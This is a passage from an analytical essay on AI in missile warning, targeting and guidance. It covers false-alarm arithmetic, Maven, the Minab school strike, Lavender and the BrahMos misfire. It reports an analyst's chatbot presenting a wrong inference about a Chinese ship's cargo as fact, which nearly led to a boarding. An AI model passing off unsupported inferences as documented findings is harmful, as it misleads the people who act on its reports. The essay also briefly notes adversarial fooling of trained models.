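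The right threshold depends on the consequences of reacting to an alarm or ignoring it. Let *P* be the probability that an attack is under way, *C* the harm from missing a real attack and *D* the harm from reacting to a false one. The expected harm is *P* × *C* from ignoring the signal and (1 − *P*) × *D* from reacting, so reacting is better when *P* is greater than *D* / (*C* + *D*). If missing a real attack is a thousand times as harmful as reacting to a false one, reacting is better once the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.1 percent.

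That is reasonable when the reaction is a telephone call between duty officers. Starting bomber engines is a more serious step, and launching nuclear weapons at a country that hasn't attacked would be about the worst mistake possible. Each further step needs stronger evidence than the one before, which is roughly how NORAD's escalating conferences worked. A single confidence-scored alert sent to several users at once could be strong enough evidence for one of them and far too weak for another.

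### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

The threshold determines two rates. The hit rate *h* is the chance of an alarm on a day when there is an attack, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the chance of one on a day when there isn't. Neither tells an officer what he wants to know, which is how likely an attack is now that the alarm has gone off. For that he also needs the base rate *p*, the chance of an attack on any given day before he considers the alarm. Bayes' rule combines the three:

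P(attack given alarm) = *h p* / (*h p* + *f* (1 − *p*))

The top of the fraction is the chance of a correct alarm. The bottom is the chance of any alarm, correct or false.

Nobody knows *p*, so these figures are only illustrations. Suppose *p* = 0.000001, or about one attack in 2,700 years, *h* = 0.99, and *f* = 0.001, or one false alarm in a little under three years. A billion days would then include 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them and raise about a million false alarms. Only about 0.1 percent of alarms would signal a real attack, even though the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises no false alarm on 99.9 percent of peaceful days.

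A better hit rate barely helps, since even a perfect *h* of 1 leaves the share of correct alarms at 0.1 percent. Cutting *f* a hundredfold, to 0.00001, helps much more, because it reduces the million false alarms to 10,000 and raises the share of correct alarms to about 9 percent. Ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. The critics are therefore right that alarms for rare events are mostly false, though supporters of AI are also right that lowering the false-alarm rate helps a lot.

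The base rate also changes with politics. If officers put the chance of an attack during a severe crisis at one in a thousand per day, the original system's alarm would be right about half the time, even with the same sensors and software. This reasoning can be sensible, but it relies heavily on whatever convinced the officers that an attack was more likely. If that was an intelligence summary containing an error, perhaps from a chatbot, the error would make every later blip on the screen look more credible.

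### What a second sensor adds

Requiring two independent sensors to agree makes an alarm more reliable than any realistic improvement to a single sensor could. Suppose each has a false-alarm rate of 0.001, and officers take a warning seriously only if both report an attack. On a day without an attack, the chance that both are wrong is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The joint hit rate drops slightly, to about 0.98, because a miss by either sensor is now enough to prevent a warning. An alarm from both is right about 49 percent of the time.

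These results hold only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, such as a shared computer, both will be wrong together on about one day in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as before, and the figure falls to about 1 percent.

| Arrangement | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
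| One sensor | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| One sensor, far fewer false alarms | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.000001 | 0.98 | 49% |
| Two sensors, a tenth of false alarms shared | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 1% |

A third independent sensor of the same quality would bring the figure to about 99.9 percent. If the shared fault affects all three sensors, however, the figure stays at about 1 percent. Removing one shared fault may therefore make a warning system safer than adding another sensor would.

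### One model for every sensor

This matters for AI because the main purpose of many new systems is to combine data from different sources, which older systems often kept apart. Sodders reports that with FORGE, one system will process all of the data centrally and later take in data from the large ground radars. An officer in the program describes correlating a hit from SBIRS with what the radar shows. In The War Zone's *U.S. Must Fuse Missile Warning And Defense To Defeat Future Threats*, a Space Command general says he wants information from missile warning, missile defense and the tracking of objects in space to go into one place.

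A faint infrared signal and a faint radar echo may each be too weak to count alone, but convincing if they come from the same place at the same moment. A model that combines both signals can find attacks that two separate detectors would miss.

But the infrared and radar readings may then stop being separate evidence. A model that has learned that strong infrared signals and radar echoes usually occur together may treat a doubtful echo as a missile because the infrared signal is strong. An officer who then sees "infrared and radar agree" is counting the infrared signal twice. He believes the situation matches the third row of the table, when it may match the fourth.

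Even with central processing, the Space Force could run a separate detector on each sensor's data, show operators each result, and use the combined model only as an additional source. Direct feeds from the sensors helped expose the faulty chip in June 1980, and they would also help expose a faulty model. It's unclear from the public descriptions of FORGE whether the radar data will keep its own path to the command posts, and this is one of the more important unknowns.

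Separate models may also share faults. If two contractors train their models on the same recordings or with the same simulator, the models can end up with the same blind spots. They would then fail together, even though they appear on an organization chart as independent checks.

### Faults particular to trained models

A machine learning model can learn quite well what a rocket plume looks like, because there are many recordings of missile launches from tests, space programs and wars. But no large nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so the model has no real examples from which to learn what distinguishes the start of a nuclear war from an exercise. The problem is worse for the "left of launch" systems that The New Republic describes, which are supposed to predict a launch before there is any plume to detect.

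The same shortage makes it hard to test the finished system. If a system runs for *n* days without a false alarm, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that its daily false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a daily rate of 0.00001 this way would take 300,000 days, or more than 800 years. The detection rate for individual missiles is easier to confirm, since 300 recorded launches without a miss would support a figure of 99 percent. Engineers can replay old recordings to speed up the testing, but the recordings contain only causes of false alarms that have already occurred.

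Developers usually simulate the attack data they lack. A model trained on synthetic attacks learns the simulator's assumptions about how an enemy would fight, and perhaps also small regularities in the artificial images that real sensors would never produce. If test data leaked into the live system, as happened in November 1979, such a model might be especially likely to mistake it for a real attack, because the data would closely match its training examples.

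Distribution shift is a risk even where there are plenty of real data. Northrop's John Stengel told C4ISRNET, in an interview quoted by Defense News, that whenever countries change their missiles or develop new ones, his company has to add them to the training scenarios. Until it does, the model's training data don't cover those missiles. Hypersonic weapons can maneuver and are harder to track than ordinary ballistic missiles. The Pentagon is also adding constellations in low and medium orbits to its few large satellites far from Earth, and a model that works well on images from the old satellites may do worse on images from the new ones.

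Frequent updates can reduce this problem, and SciTec says that it can now continuously deliver improvements into the operational system. But each new version of a trained model may behave differently on some input that the old version handled correctly, so somebody has to repeat the tests after every update. Checking that this happens could be part of the fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends.

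A model's confidence scores can also be misleading. A model is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the alerts it scores at 90 percent are correct. Trained models are often poorly calibrated, especially on unfamiliar inputs, where they can be very confident and wrong. A simpler problem comes from the training data. Developers often train a detector on roughly equal numbers of missiles and harmless signals, because it would learn little from a million harmless signals and one missile. A score of 99.9 percent from such a model means that, in this balanced mix, the signal is 999 times as likely to come from a missile as from something harmless. If the real base rate is one in a million, the probability of a missile is still only about 0.1 percent. Engineers know how to correct for this, but they need a value for the base rate, and nobody has one for nuclear attacks.

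bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from a German research institute, takes the point further. Brightness, size and other sensor values are vague and incomplete, so even a very good AI system cannot always be right, and the staff will hardly have time to check it. They "can only believe what the machine delivers". The first part is sound and applies equally to older software and to people. The second is too strong as a general rule, since officers did check their computers within minutes in 1979 and 1980. It is more plausible for a missile with a short flight time, or for a model whose inputs the operators can't see.

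Besides these accidental errors, an adversary might deliberately deceive a model to hide an attack or cause a false alarm, either by shaping what its sensors detect or by tampering with its data. Researchers have repeatedly found that changes a person would hardly notice can make a trained model misclassify an input. Deception also undermines the calculation for two sensors, because an adversary who knows that officers wait for both to agree has a reason to try to fool both.

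### The case that AI reduces false alarms

The argument for using machine learning in missile warning is that crews can't keep up with the volume of data without a trained filter. Space Force crews track thousands of potential missile events each month, according to Defense News. Stengel expects better sensors to make the job harder, because a more sensitive sensor also picks up more things that aren't missiles. Crews who have to review too many false tracks will get tired and may dismiss a real one.

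The one published result is in Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, which reports some 1,200 false alarms for each real missile launch and says that Northrop's algorithms reduce false tracks from some of the SBIRS satellites by 80 percent. If the reduction applied to all 1,200, about 240 would remain, and the share of tracks that are real would rise from 0.08 percent to about 0.4 percent. This would save a lot of work, but real launches would still be rare among the signals.

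The figure calls for caution because it comes from the company that sells the software, and it counts false tracks at the start of the process, almost none of which would have led to a conference of generals. It also leaves out how many real missiles the filter marks as false. Stengel says the aim is to lose none, and the software still shows doubtful tracks to the operator, which should limit the harm. A fivefold increase in false tracks from more sensitive sensors would cancel the gain.

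A filter of this kind determines whether the object is a missile. Most real launches are tests, space launches or shots in a regional war, so an officer still has to decide whether this one is part of an attack on his country. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was real, so even a perfect filter would have passed the warning on to an officer. Agahi similarly writes that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge the threat.

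AI can help in other ways that depend less on rare examples. Agahi suggests that software could detect broken equipment by looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings. There are large amounts of data on how working sensors and data links behave, so their normal behavior is much easier to learn than what a nuclear attack looks like. Such a monitor might well have caught the random digits of June 1980. Hays lists routine monitoring of sensors and communications among the low-risk uses of AI in nuclear command. He puts threat assessment by opaque models in the highest-risk category when it drives a decision to launch on warning.

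A model could learn to recognize sunlight on clouds, the usual explanation for the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Hays reports that developers are exploring AI to tell real threats from solar reflections and space debris, and that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for picking out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Because these false signals recur, developers can collect examples and measure whether a new model handles them better. A new kind of false signal would still be a problem the first time it appeared, as it was for the engineers at Thule.

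The last benefit is more time to decide. If software detects a missile earlier and tracks it for longer, officers learn sooner where it is going and may be able to wait for radar before they act. Correll thinks AI could also give leaders more warning by flagging signs of change in intelligence long before an analyst would. But the extra time helps officers only if they use it to check the alarm. Hays warns that speeding up the process with automation could bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first signal. In the two-sensor example, acting before the second sensor reports would lower the share of correct alarms from 49 percent back to 0.1 percent.

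## AI errors in choosing and checking targets

Software that helps choose targets usually works under less time pressure than missile warning software, because planners can prepare a file on a fixed site years before a strike. The danger is that the site changes in the meantime, because a long-range missile flies to the coordinates in the file even if the description of the site is out of date.

### How a target is made

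Armed forces organize the work differently, but a planned strike on a fixed site has roughly these steps:

1. Analysts gather data about an area, such as satellite images, intercepted communications and radar signals.
2. They classify what they find. A group of buildings becomes "naval barracks", or a long vehicle under a net becomes "missile launcher".
3. They build a file that gives the object's location, its function and the military reason for striking it.
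4. Other people check the file. Intelligence staff can confirm that the information is accurate, which is called target vetting. Commanders, with legal advice, decide whether the target is lawful and whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable.
5. Specialists choose a weapon and fix the aim point, meaning the exact coordinates that the missile should hit.

Each step relies on the one before. A specialist who chooses an aim point for "naval barracks" works out how to collapse barracks and has little reason to look for a playground. Each step adds detail to the file and makes it look better researched, but most of that detail has nothing to do with whether the buildings are still barracks. When the target is a mobile missile launcher, which may drive away within the hour, the staff have only minutes to complete all these steps.

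### What Maven does

In February 2024, after American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, a senior technology official at US Central Command said that the Maven Smart System's machine learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. The official described software that looked through images for possible threats. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, says this was the first time the US military had publicly made such a statement about individual strikes.

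Two years later Maven was involved in nearly every step. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that in the Iran war Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepts into one picture of the battlefield, found the American unit best placed to strike a target, and drafted plans that specified which munitions to use. By then language models were also in use alongside the image software. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* says that tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards.

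*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed a target or only that it showed one on a map. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* confirmed Claude's role through two sources, but the Pentagon had not yet explained exactly how it used the model. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

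Public measurements of Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. At those rates, an analyst who accepted Maven's labels without checking them would have made more errors than one working without it. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

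The software has probably improved since then. The figures also don't distinguish between objects Maven missed and objects it misidentified, and misidentification is more dangerous before a strike. They measure how well Maven recognized objects in images, whereas the two best-documented targeting errors of 2026 concerned what a cargo document meant and what a building was used for.

### The Chinese ship

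A false intelligence report that circulated in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. A chatbot had supplied the report's main conclusion, that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026).

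The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to the retelling in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. A language model produces text that is likely to follow from its input, and its inferences read as fluently as facts taken from a document. A reader has to check the documents to tell them apart.

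The analyst was the first person who could have done that. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had added a wrong interpretation. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says military decision-makers are used to trusting this kind of document. NORAD's 1979 false alarm was convincing for a similar reason, since the simulated missiles appeared on the screens that normally showed real ones.

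The report then reached commanders, who treated it as accurate. Nobody has said publicly which checks it went through first. Many people must have worked on the boarding plan, but their job was to figure out how to stop the ship, so they would have had little reason to question what was in its hold. By the time anyone did, military aircraft were in the air and armed teams were getting ready to board.

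Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that its contents came from a chatbot that had got the cargo wrong, and they called the operation off, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The accounts don't explain why the officials looked again. It may have been a routine final review, which the military could rely on next time, or it may have been luck that somebody felt uneasy.

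The story comes entirely from four unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* says Central Command did not immediately reply either. The many other news reports mostly repeat CNN, so they add little evidence. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The chatbot may have invented the cargo or misread an ambiguous item, such as industrial equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

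People make this kind of mistake without chatbots. In 2002 the CIA judged that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, and investigators later concluded that the tubes were for artillery rockets. But specialists at the Department of Energy had disagreed, and their objection was on record. When one analyst writes a report with a chatbot, there may be no record of disagreement.

It's hard to say how common such errors are. One of CNN's sources said this hallucination was not an isolated case in the intelligence agencies, according to *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account from Știrile ProTV. Experienced officials, including some who favor AI, told CNN that the tools pressure analysts to publish faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were quicker to trust the tools. The sources also said the military has no common guidelines for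 catching AI mistakes in targeting. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. Most of their tens of millions of prompts presumably had nothing to do with intelligence, but with so many users, even a rare error will happen repeatedly.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The missiles seem to have hit the building that planners had chosen, which the American target database listed as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the missiles malfunctioned.

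The entry was once correct, because the school's land had belonged to a military compound. Satellite images analyzed by the Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, and images from 2018 also show brightly painted structures and a football field.

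An American analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site in 2019. The note never reached the people who chose targets because the analyst's software was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

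The New York Times reported that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed these features and nobody recognized a school.

The errors described so far involve people and an old database, and several early commentators thought these fully explained the strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former officials who said so. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made a similar case in April in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She recalls an American strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another American strike in 2021 that killed 10 civilians after a misidentification.

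An even closer precedent, though it did not involve machine learning, is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three citizens of a nuclear-armed country. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that analysts had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy's correct location, and that no reviewer had caught the mistake.

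Later findings point to a larger role for AI. In September 2026, Bloomberg published an account based on information from more than two dozen current and former American officials. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check whether each one suited the operation's aims, but with Maven much of that work took minutes.

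Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, because the software may have worked as the contract required while its users assumed it was also doing a check that nobody had built into it. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users sometimes expect AI systems to do things the contracts don't require. In experiments on automation bias, people have shown a similar tendency to assume that nothing is wrong when a machine gives no warning.

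The best-supported claim about AI's role in the school strike is that reliance on it weakened the human check. No published finding shows that a model classified the school as a military building from images. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that AI independently chose to attack the school. Maven may have passed on the old entry and moved it up the list, which seems plausible given how the military used the system but remains unproven. In the formula *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*), the wrong entry belongs to *p* and came from people and an old database. AI increased the number of targets *n* and apparently reduced the share of errors caught *c*.

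Officials involved in the inquiry said nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, which had been cut back, reviewed the site. Target vetting is optional under American doctrine, and it's unclear whether Central Command asked for it. But a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The US government has not published the inquiry. By March, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026), but more than 120 days after the strike the government had neither released findings nor directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). Everything known about Maven's role comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software rather than colleagues. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the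 strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

### Lavender's disputed error rate

The most quoted error rate for AI targeting comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to score people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent of them correct. They said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to make sure that the target was a man.

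The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal conditions for an attack.

No outsider has been able to test either account. If the 10 percent error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake, but the rate came from one sample and may not hold for the whole list. The rate also depends on who counted as a militant. Abraham's sources said the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to Hamas.

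Lavender identified individuals rather than missile sites, so its 10 percent error rate is a poor guide to errors in a long-range strike. The 20-second review time is more relevant. At that pace, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or roughly a week's work for five people.

### How speed and volume reduce checking

Checking takes time, and AI increases the supply of targets much faster than an army can train reviewers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a headquarters has 50 reviewers who each work 10 hours a day, which gives 30,000 minutes of checking a day. One target file in a hundred contains a serious error. A full check, with recent images and a search of other databases, takes 45 minutes and catches 90 percent of these errors. When there is no time for a full check, a reviewer glances at the file and catches 20 percent. For simplicity, a glance counts as taking no time.

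| Targets a day | Minutes available per target | Share that get a full check | Files with a serious error | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 100% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 67% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 13% | 50 | 35 |

Raising the number of targets from 100 to 5,000 a day, a 50-fold increase, multiplies undetected errors by about 350. At 1,000 targets a day, the software would have to reduce the share of bad files from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent to get back to 0.1 undetected errors a day. Hiring would help more, since 75 reviewers could fully check all 1,000 files and would miss one error a day.

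This example looks too pessimistic in some ways about real headquarters. Software can save reviewers time by collecting the documents they need, and a sensible staff would spend longer checking a building in a town than a radar in the desert.

But reviewers are scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. The American military seems to have lost people who could check targets while it was gaining the capacity to propose thousands of them. Shanahan also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

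### Mistaking a nuclear target for a conventional one

So far the errors have endangered civilians or a Chinese ship. When nuclear weapons are nearby, planners could also aim at a conventional target and unknowingly strike part of the adversary's nuclear forces. The adversary might take this for the start of an attack on its deterrent.

Better image recognition may not help at all with a dual-capable missile. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces, crews of China's DF-26 can quickly swap its conventional and nuclear warheads. A model may correctly label a vehicle "DF-26 launcher", but the most important fact is which type of warhead the missile carries, and the image usually doesn't show that. An analyst would need other clues, such as which unit the launcher belongs to, who guards it, or whether it has recently visited a warhead store.

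The risk of hitting a nuclear launcher by mistake rises with the number of targets struck. Suppose a country has 200 identical launchers, 20 of them with nuclear warheads, and an enemy strikes 50 at random. The chance that at least one of the 50 is nuclear is more than 99 percent. Suppose instead that AI uses other clues to recognize 18 of the 20 nuclear launchers, and planners remove them from the list. Even then, a random strike on 50 of the remaining 182 would have about a 47 percent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher. If the enemy struck only five of the 182, the chance would fall to about 5 percent.

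Command posts raise a different problem, because one headquarters may control both conventional and nuclear units. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has warned for years about this mixing of forces, which he calls entanglement. Software that looks for busy radio traffic can find such a headquarters and correctly label it a command post for conventional missiles. The label would leave out the nuclear units, and a reviewer who checked only whether it was true would approve the target.

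A warhead store may look like any other ammunition bunker, and a government that moves warheads into an old depot will try to leave no visible sign of them. The target file for the school in Minab was wrong even though the school had walls, a playground and painted markings. Intelligence about nuclear sites is also among the most closely guarded, so an analyst's warning might well sit in a system that most target planners can't open. Secrecy would then leave the target file wrong, as an old database did at Minab.

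Training data are also scarce. A developer can find thousands of images of trucks and tanks but few of confirmed warhead storage sites, and the known sites may not resemble those a country hides most carefully. A model could learn to recognize the obvious sites, such as those with several fences and a guarded railway line, and classify everything else as ordinary.

### What AI could catch

Software should be good at detecting the kind of error in the Minab file. A program could compare the images in each file with recent ones and flag new walls or playgrounds. It could also search every intelligence database for notes about the same coordinates, and would have found the analyst's 2019 note if anyone had connected the systems. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Such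 a program can check every target on a list of thousands, including those a tired reviewer would only glance at.

After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many they found, how serious these were, or how many bad files the functions missed.

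In the invented headquarters, 3.3 errors get through at 1,000 targets a day without a tool of this kind. Suppose software flags 200 files, including 8 of the 10 bad ones. If the reviewers check the flagged files fully and use their remaining time on the others, about 1.6 errors get through. But if the software flags only 3 of the 10 bad files and the reviewers trust it so much that they merely glance at the unflagged files, 5.9 errors get through, more than with no tool. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, something similar happened before the Minab strike, when staff relied on warnings that never came.

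A similar screen could protect against strikes on nuclear forces. The simplest version, which needs no AI, would compare every proposed target with a list of known nuclear sites and units, and a person with the right clearance would review each match. A trained model could add to the list sites that resemble the known ones or that nuclear convoys have visited. The screen would probably work less well than one for schools, because schools appear on public maps, while governments hide their warheads. The list of suspected nuclear sites would also be dangerous, since planners could use it to attack those sites as well as to avoid them.

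## AI errors in launch and flight

A strike can go wrong even with a correct target file. The order has to reach a launch crew, the missile must launch only when the crew intends it to, and it then has to navigate to a point hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. If "controlled largely by AI" describes a real missile, trained software should be doing much of this work.

### Order and launch

A commander with the authority to strike sends an order, and the launch crew checks that it is authentic. Planners have already prepared the mission data, which include the route, the aim point and any maps the missile will compare with the ground below. The crew loads the data, and the missile's computer runs a self-test and reports whether the missile is ready. Once the crew gives the command to fire, a fixed sequence starts the batteries and ignites the motor. Keys, switches and removable cables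 guard against an accidental launch.

Conventional software can handle all of these steps. A trained model would add little, because checks such as whether a switch is closed don't require pattern recognition.

### The BrahMos accident

A launch can go badly wrong with no known AI involved. On 9 March 2022, the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. According to The Vibes' *India sacks officers over accidental missile launch into Pakistan* (2022), the missile was unarmed and came down about 125 km inside Pakistan. At nearly three times the speed of sound, it would have covered that distance in a little over two minutes. Nobody died, though Pakistan reported damage to civilian property.

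India's explanation changed. Two days after the launch, its defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). In August the air force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedure (Janes, 2022). The physical cause became public in March 2024. The air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's "combat connectors" were still attached to a junction box, according to *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan?* (Negi, 2024). The launcher was about to travel by road for an inspection, and the convoy commander should have made sure its missiles were disconnected first.

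The attached connector is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a missile has to be connected whenever a crew prepares to fire it. According to Kazmi, who writes for a Pakistani research institute, one of the dismissed officers gave a fuller account when he challenged his dismissal in court. Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma said that two colleagues had ignored and overridden on-screen safety messages and a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. Sharma had an obvious interest in blaming others. If his account is right, the software displayed a correct warning and the crew overrode it, so a more intelligent warning system would probably not have prevented the launch, but a lock that physically blocked ignition might have.

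Pakistan protested but did not retaliate, according to TurDef's *India explains the BrahMos accident in Pakistani territory*. Pakistan rejected India's "purported closure" of the case and called for a joint investigation (Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*). A lawyer for the Indian government later told the court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war" (The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*). He was defending the dismissals, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But a Pakistani official had called the BrahMos nuclear-capable, though India treats it as a conventional weapon, and radar could not have shown what it carried.

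The accident shows that keeping AI out of a launcher would not remove the risk of such launches, but not whether AI would make them more or less common.

### How a missile finds its way

Most long-range missiles rely on inertial navigation. Sensors measure every change in speed and direction, and a computer uses these to calculate the missile's position from a known starting point. An enemy can't jam this method because it needs no outside signal, but small errors accumulate. A good aircraft-grade unit drifts by roughly 1.8 km an hour. A cruise missile that flies 1,600 km at airliner speed is in the air for almost two hours, so with inertial navigation alone it could miss by more than 3 km.

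Engineers therefore add ways to correct the position during flight. Satellite navigation is the simplest, but an enemy can jam it or send false signals. Terrain matching uses a radar altimeter to measure the height of the ground along part of the route. The computer compares the measurements with a stored map and picks the place where the average difference is smallest. For example, if the altimeter measures heights of 120, 135, 150 and 140 metres, a strip of map with heights of 118, 137, 149 and 141 metres differs by 1.5 metres on average. A strip with heights of 120, 120, 130 and 150 differs by about 11 metres, so the missile is probably over the first strip. Image matching works similarly, with a camera and stored pictures.

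The American Tomahawk cruise missile used both kinds of matching long before anyone put neural networks into weapons. An engineer can check the arithmetic by hand, but the method still sometimes fails, for example over flat ground, where many strips look alike.

Some drones now use trained models to match images. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a small quadcopter, the Ghost Dragon, whose neural network compares the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. A trained model can handle new shadows or changed vegetation better than a direct comparison of pixels, but it is harder to predict which scenes will mislead it. Conventional software can limit the effect of a wrong match. For example, if inertial navigation puts the missile within 3 km of a point, a simple rule can reject a match 20 km away.

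In the last step, a missile aimed at a building can fly to stored coordinates without recognizing anything, but a ship or a mobile launcher may have moved since the launch. To find it, the missile needs a seeker, a sensor in its nose that uses radar, heat, radio signals or a camera image. A person or software has to identify the target among the objects in the seeker's view, and this is where AI could matter most during flight.

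### Which missiles fit the description

Typhon, the US Army launcher that Russia objects to in Japan, fires the Tomahawk and the SM-6. The US Navy bought the SM-6 mainly to shoot down aircraft and missiles, but it can also hit surface targets. Dark Eagle is the Army's hypersonic weapon, in which a rocket releases a glider that flies to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is launched from American aircraft. The table compares these weapons with the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile in which Ukrainian intelligence says it found an Nvidia computer.

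| Missile | How it navigates | How it finds the target | Trained models on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk, standard land-attack version | Inertial, satellite, terrain and image matching | Stored coordinates | None known |
| SM-6 | Inertial, with radio updates | Radar seeker | None known |
| Dark Eagle | Inertial and satellite | Apparently stored coordinates | None known |
| LRASM | Inertial and satellite | Radio and infrared sensors pick out a ship | Possible, method secret |
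| S-71M | Not fully known | Camera and parts of radar seekers | Possible, purpose of computer unknown |

Tomahawk and Dark Eagle missiles could use undisclosed AI, since their software is classified and the Pentagon updates it. But neither needs to recognize objects when flying to a fixed site, so the missiles Russia complains about most are poor examples of weapons under AI control.

The LRASM anti-ship missile comes closer to AI control. According to the New York Times, in a 2013 test off California the missile lost contact with its operators halfway through the flight, as planned, and then selected one of three ships on its own. Its makers call it semi-autonomous because a person decides before launch what kind of ship it should attack. They have published little about how it tells ships apart, and older software can do this by comparing a ship's outline and radio signals with a stored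 list. The missile's independence in flight is therefore better documented than its use of AI.

### The computer in the S-71M

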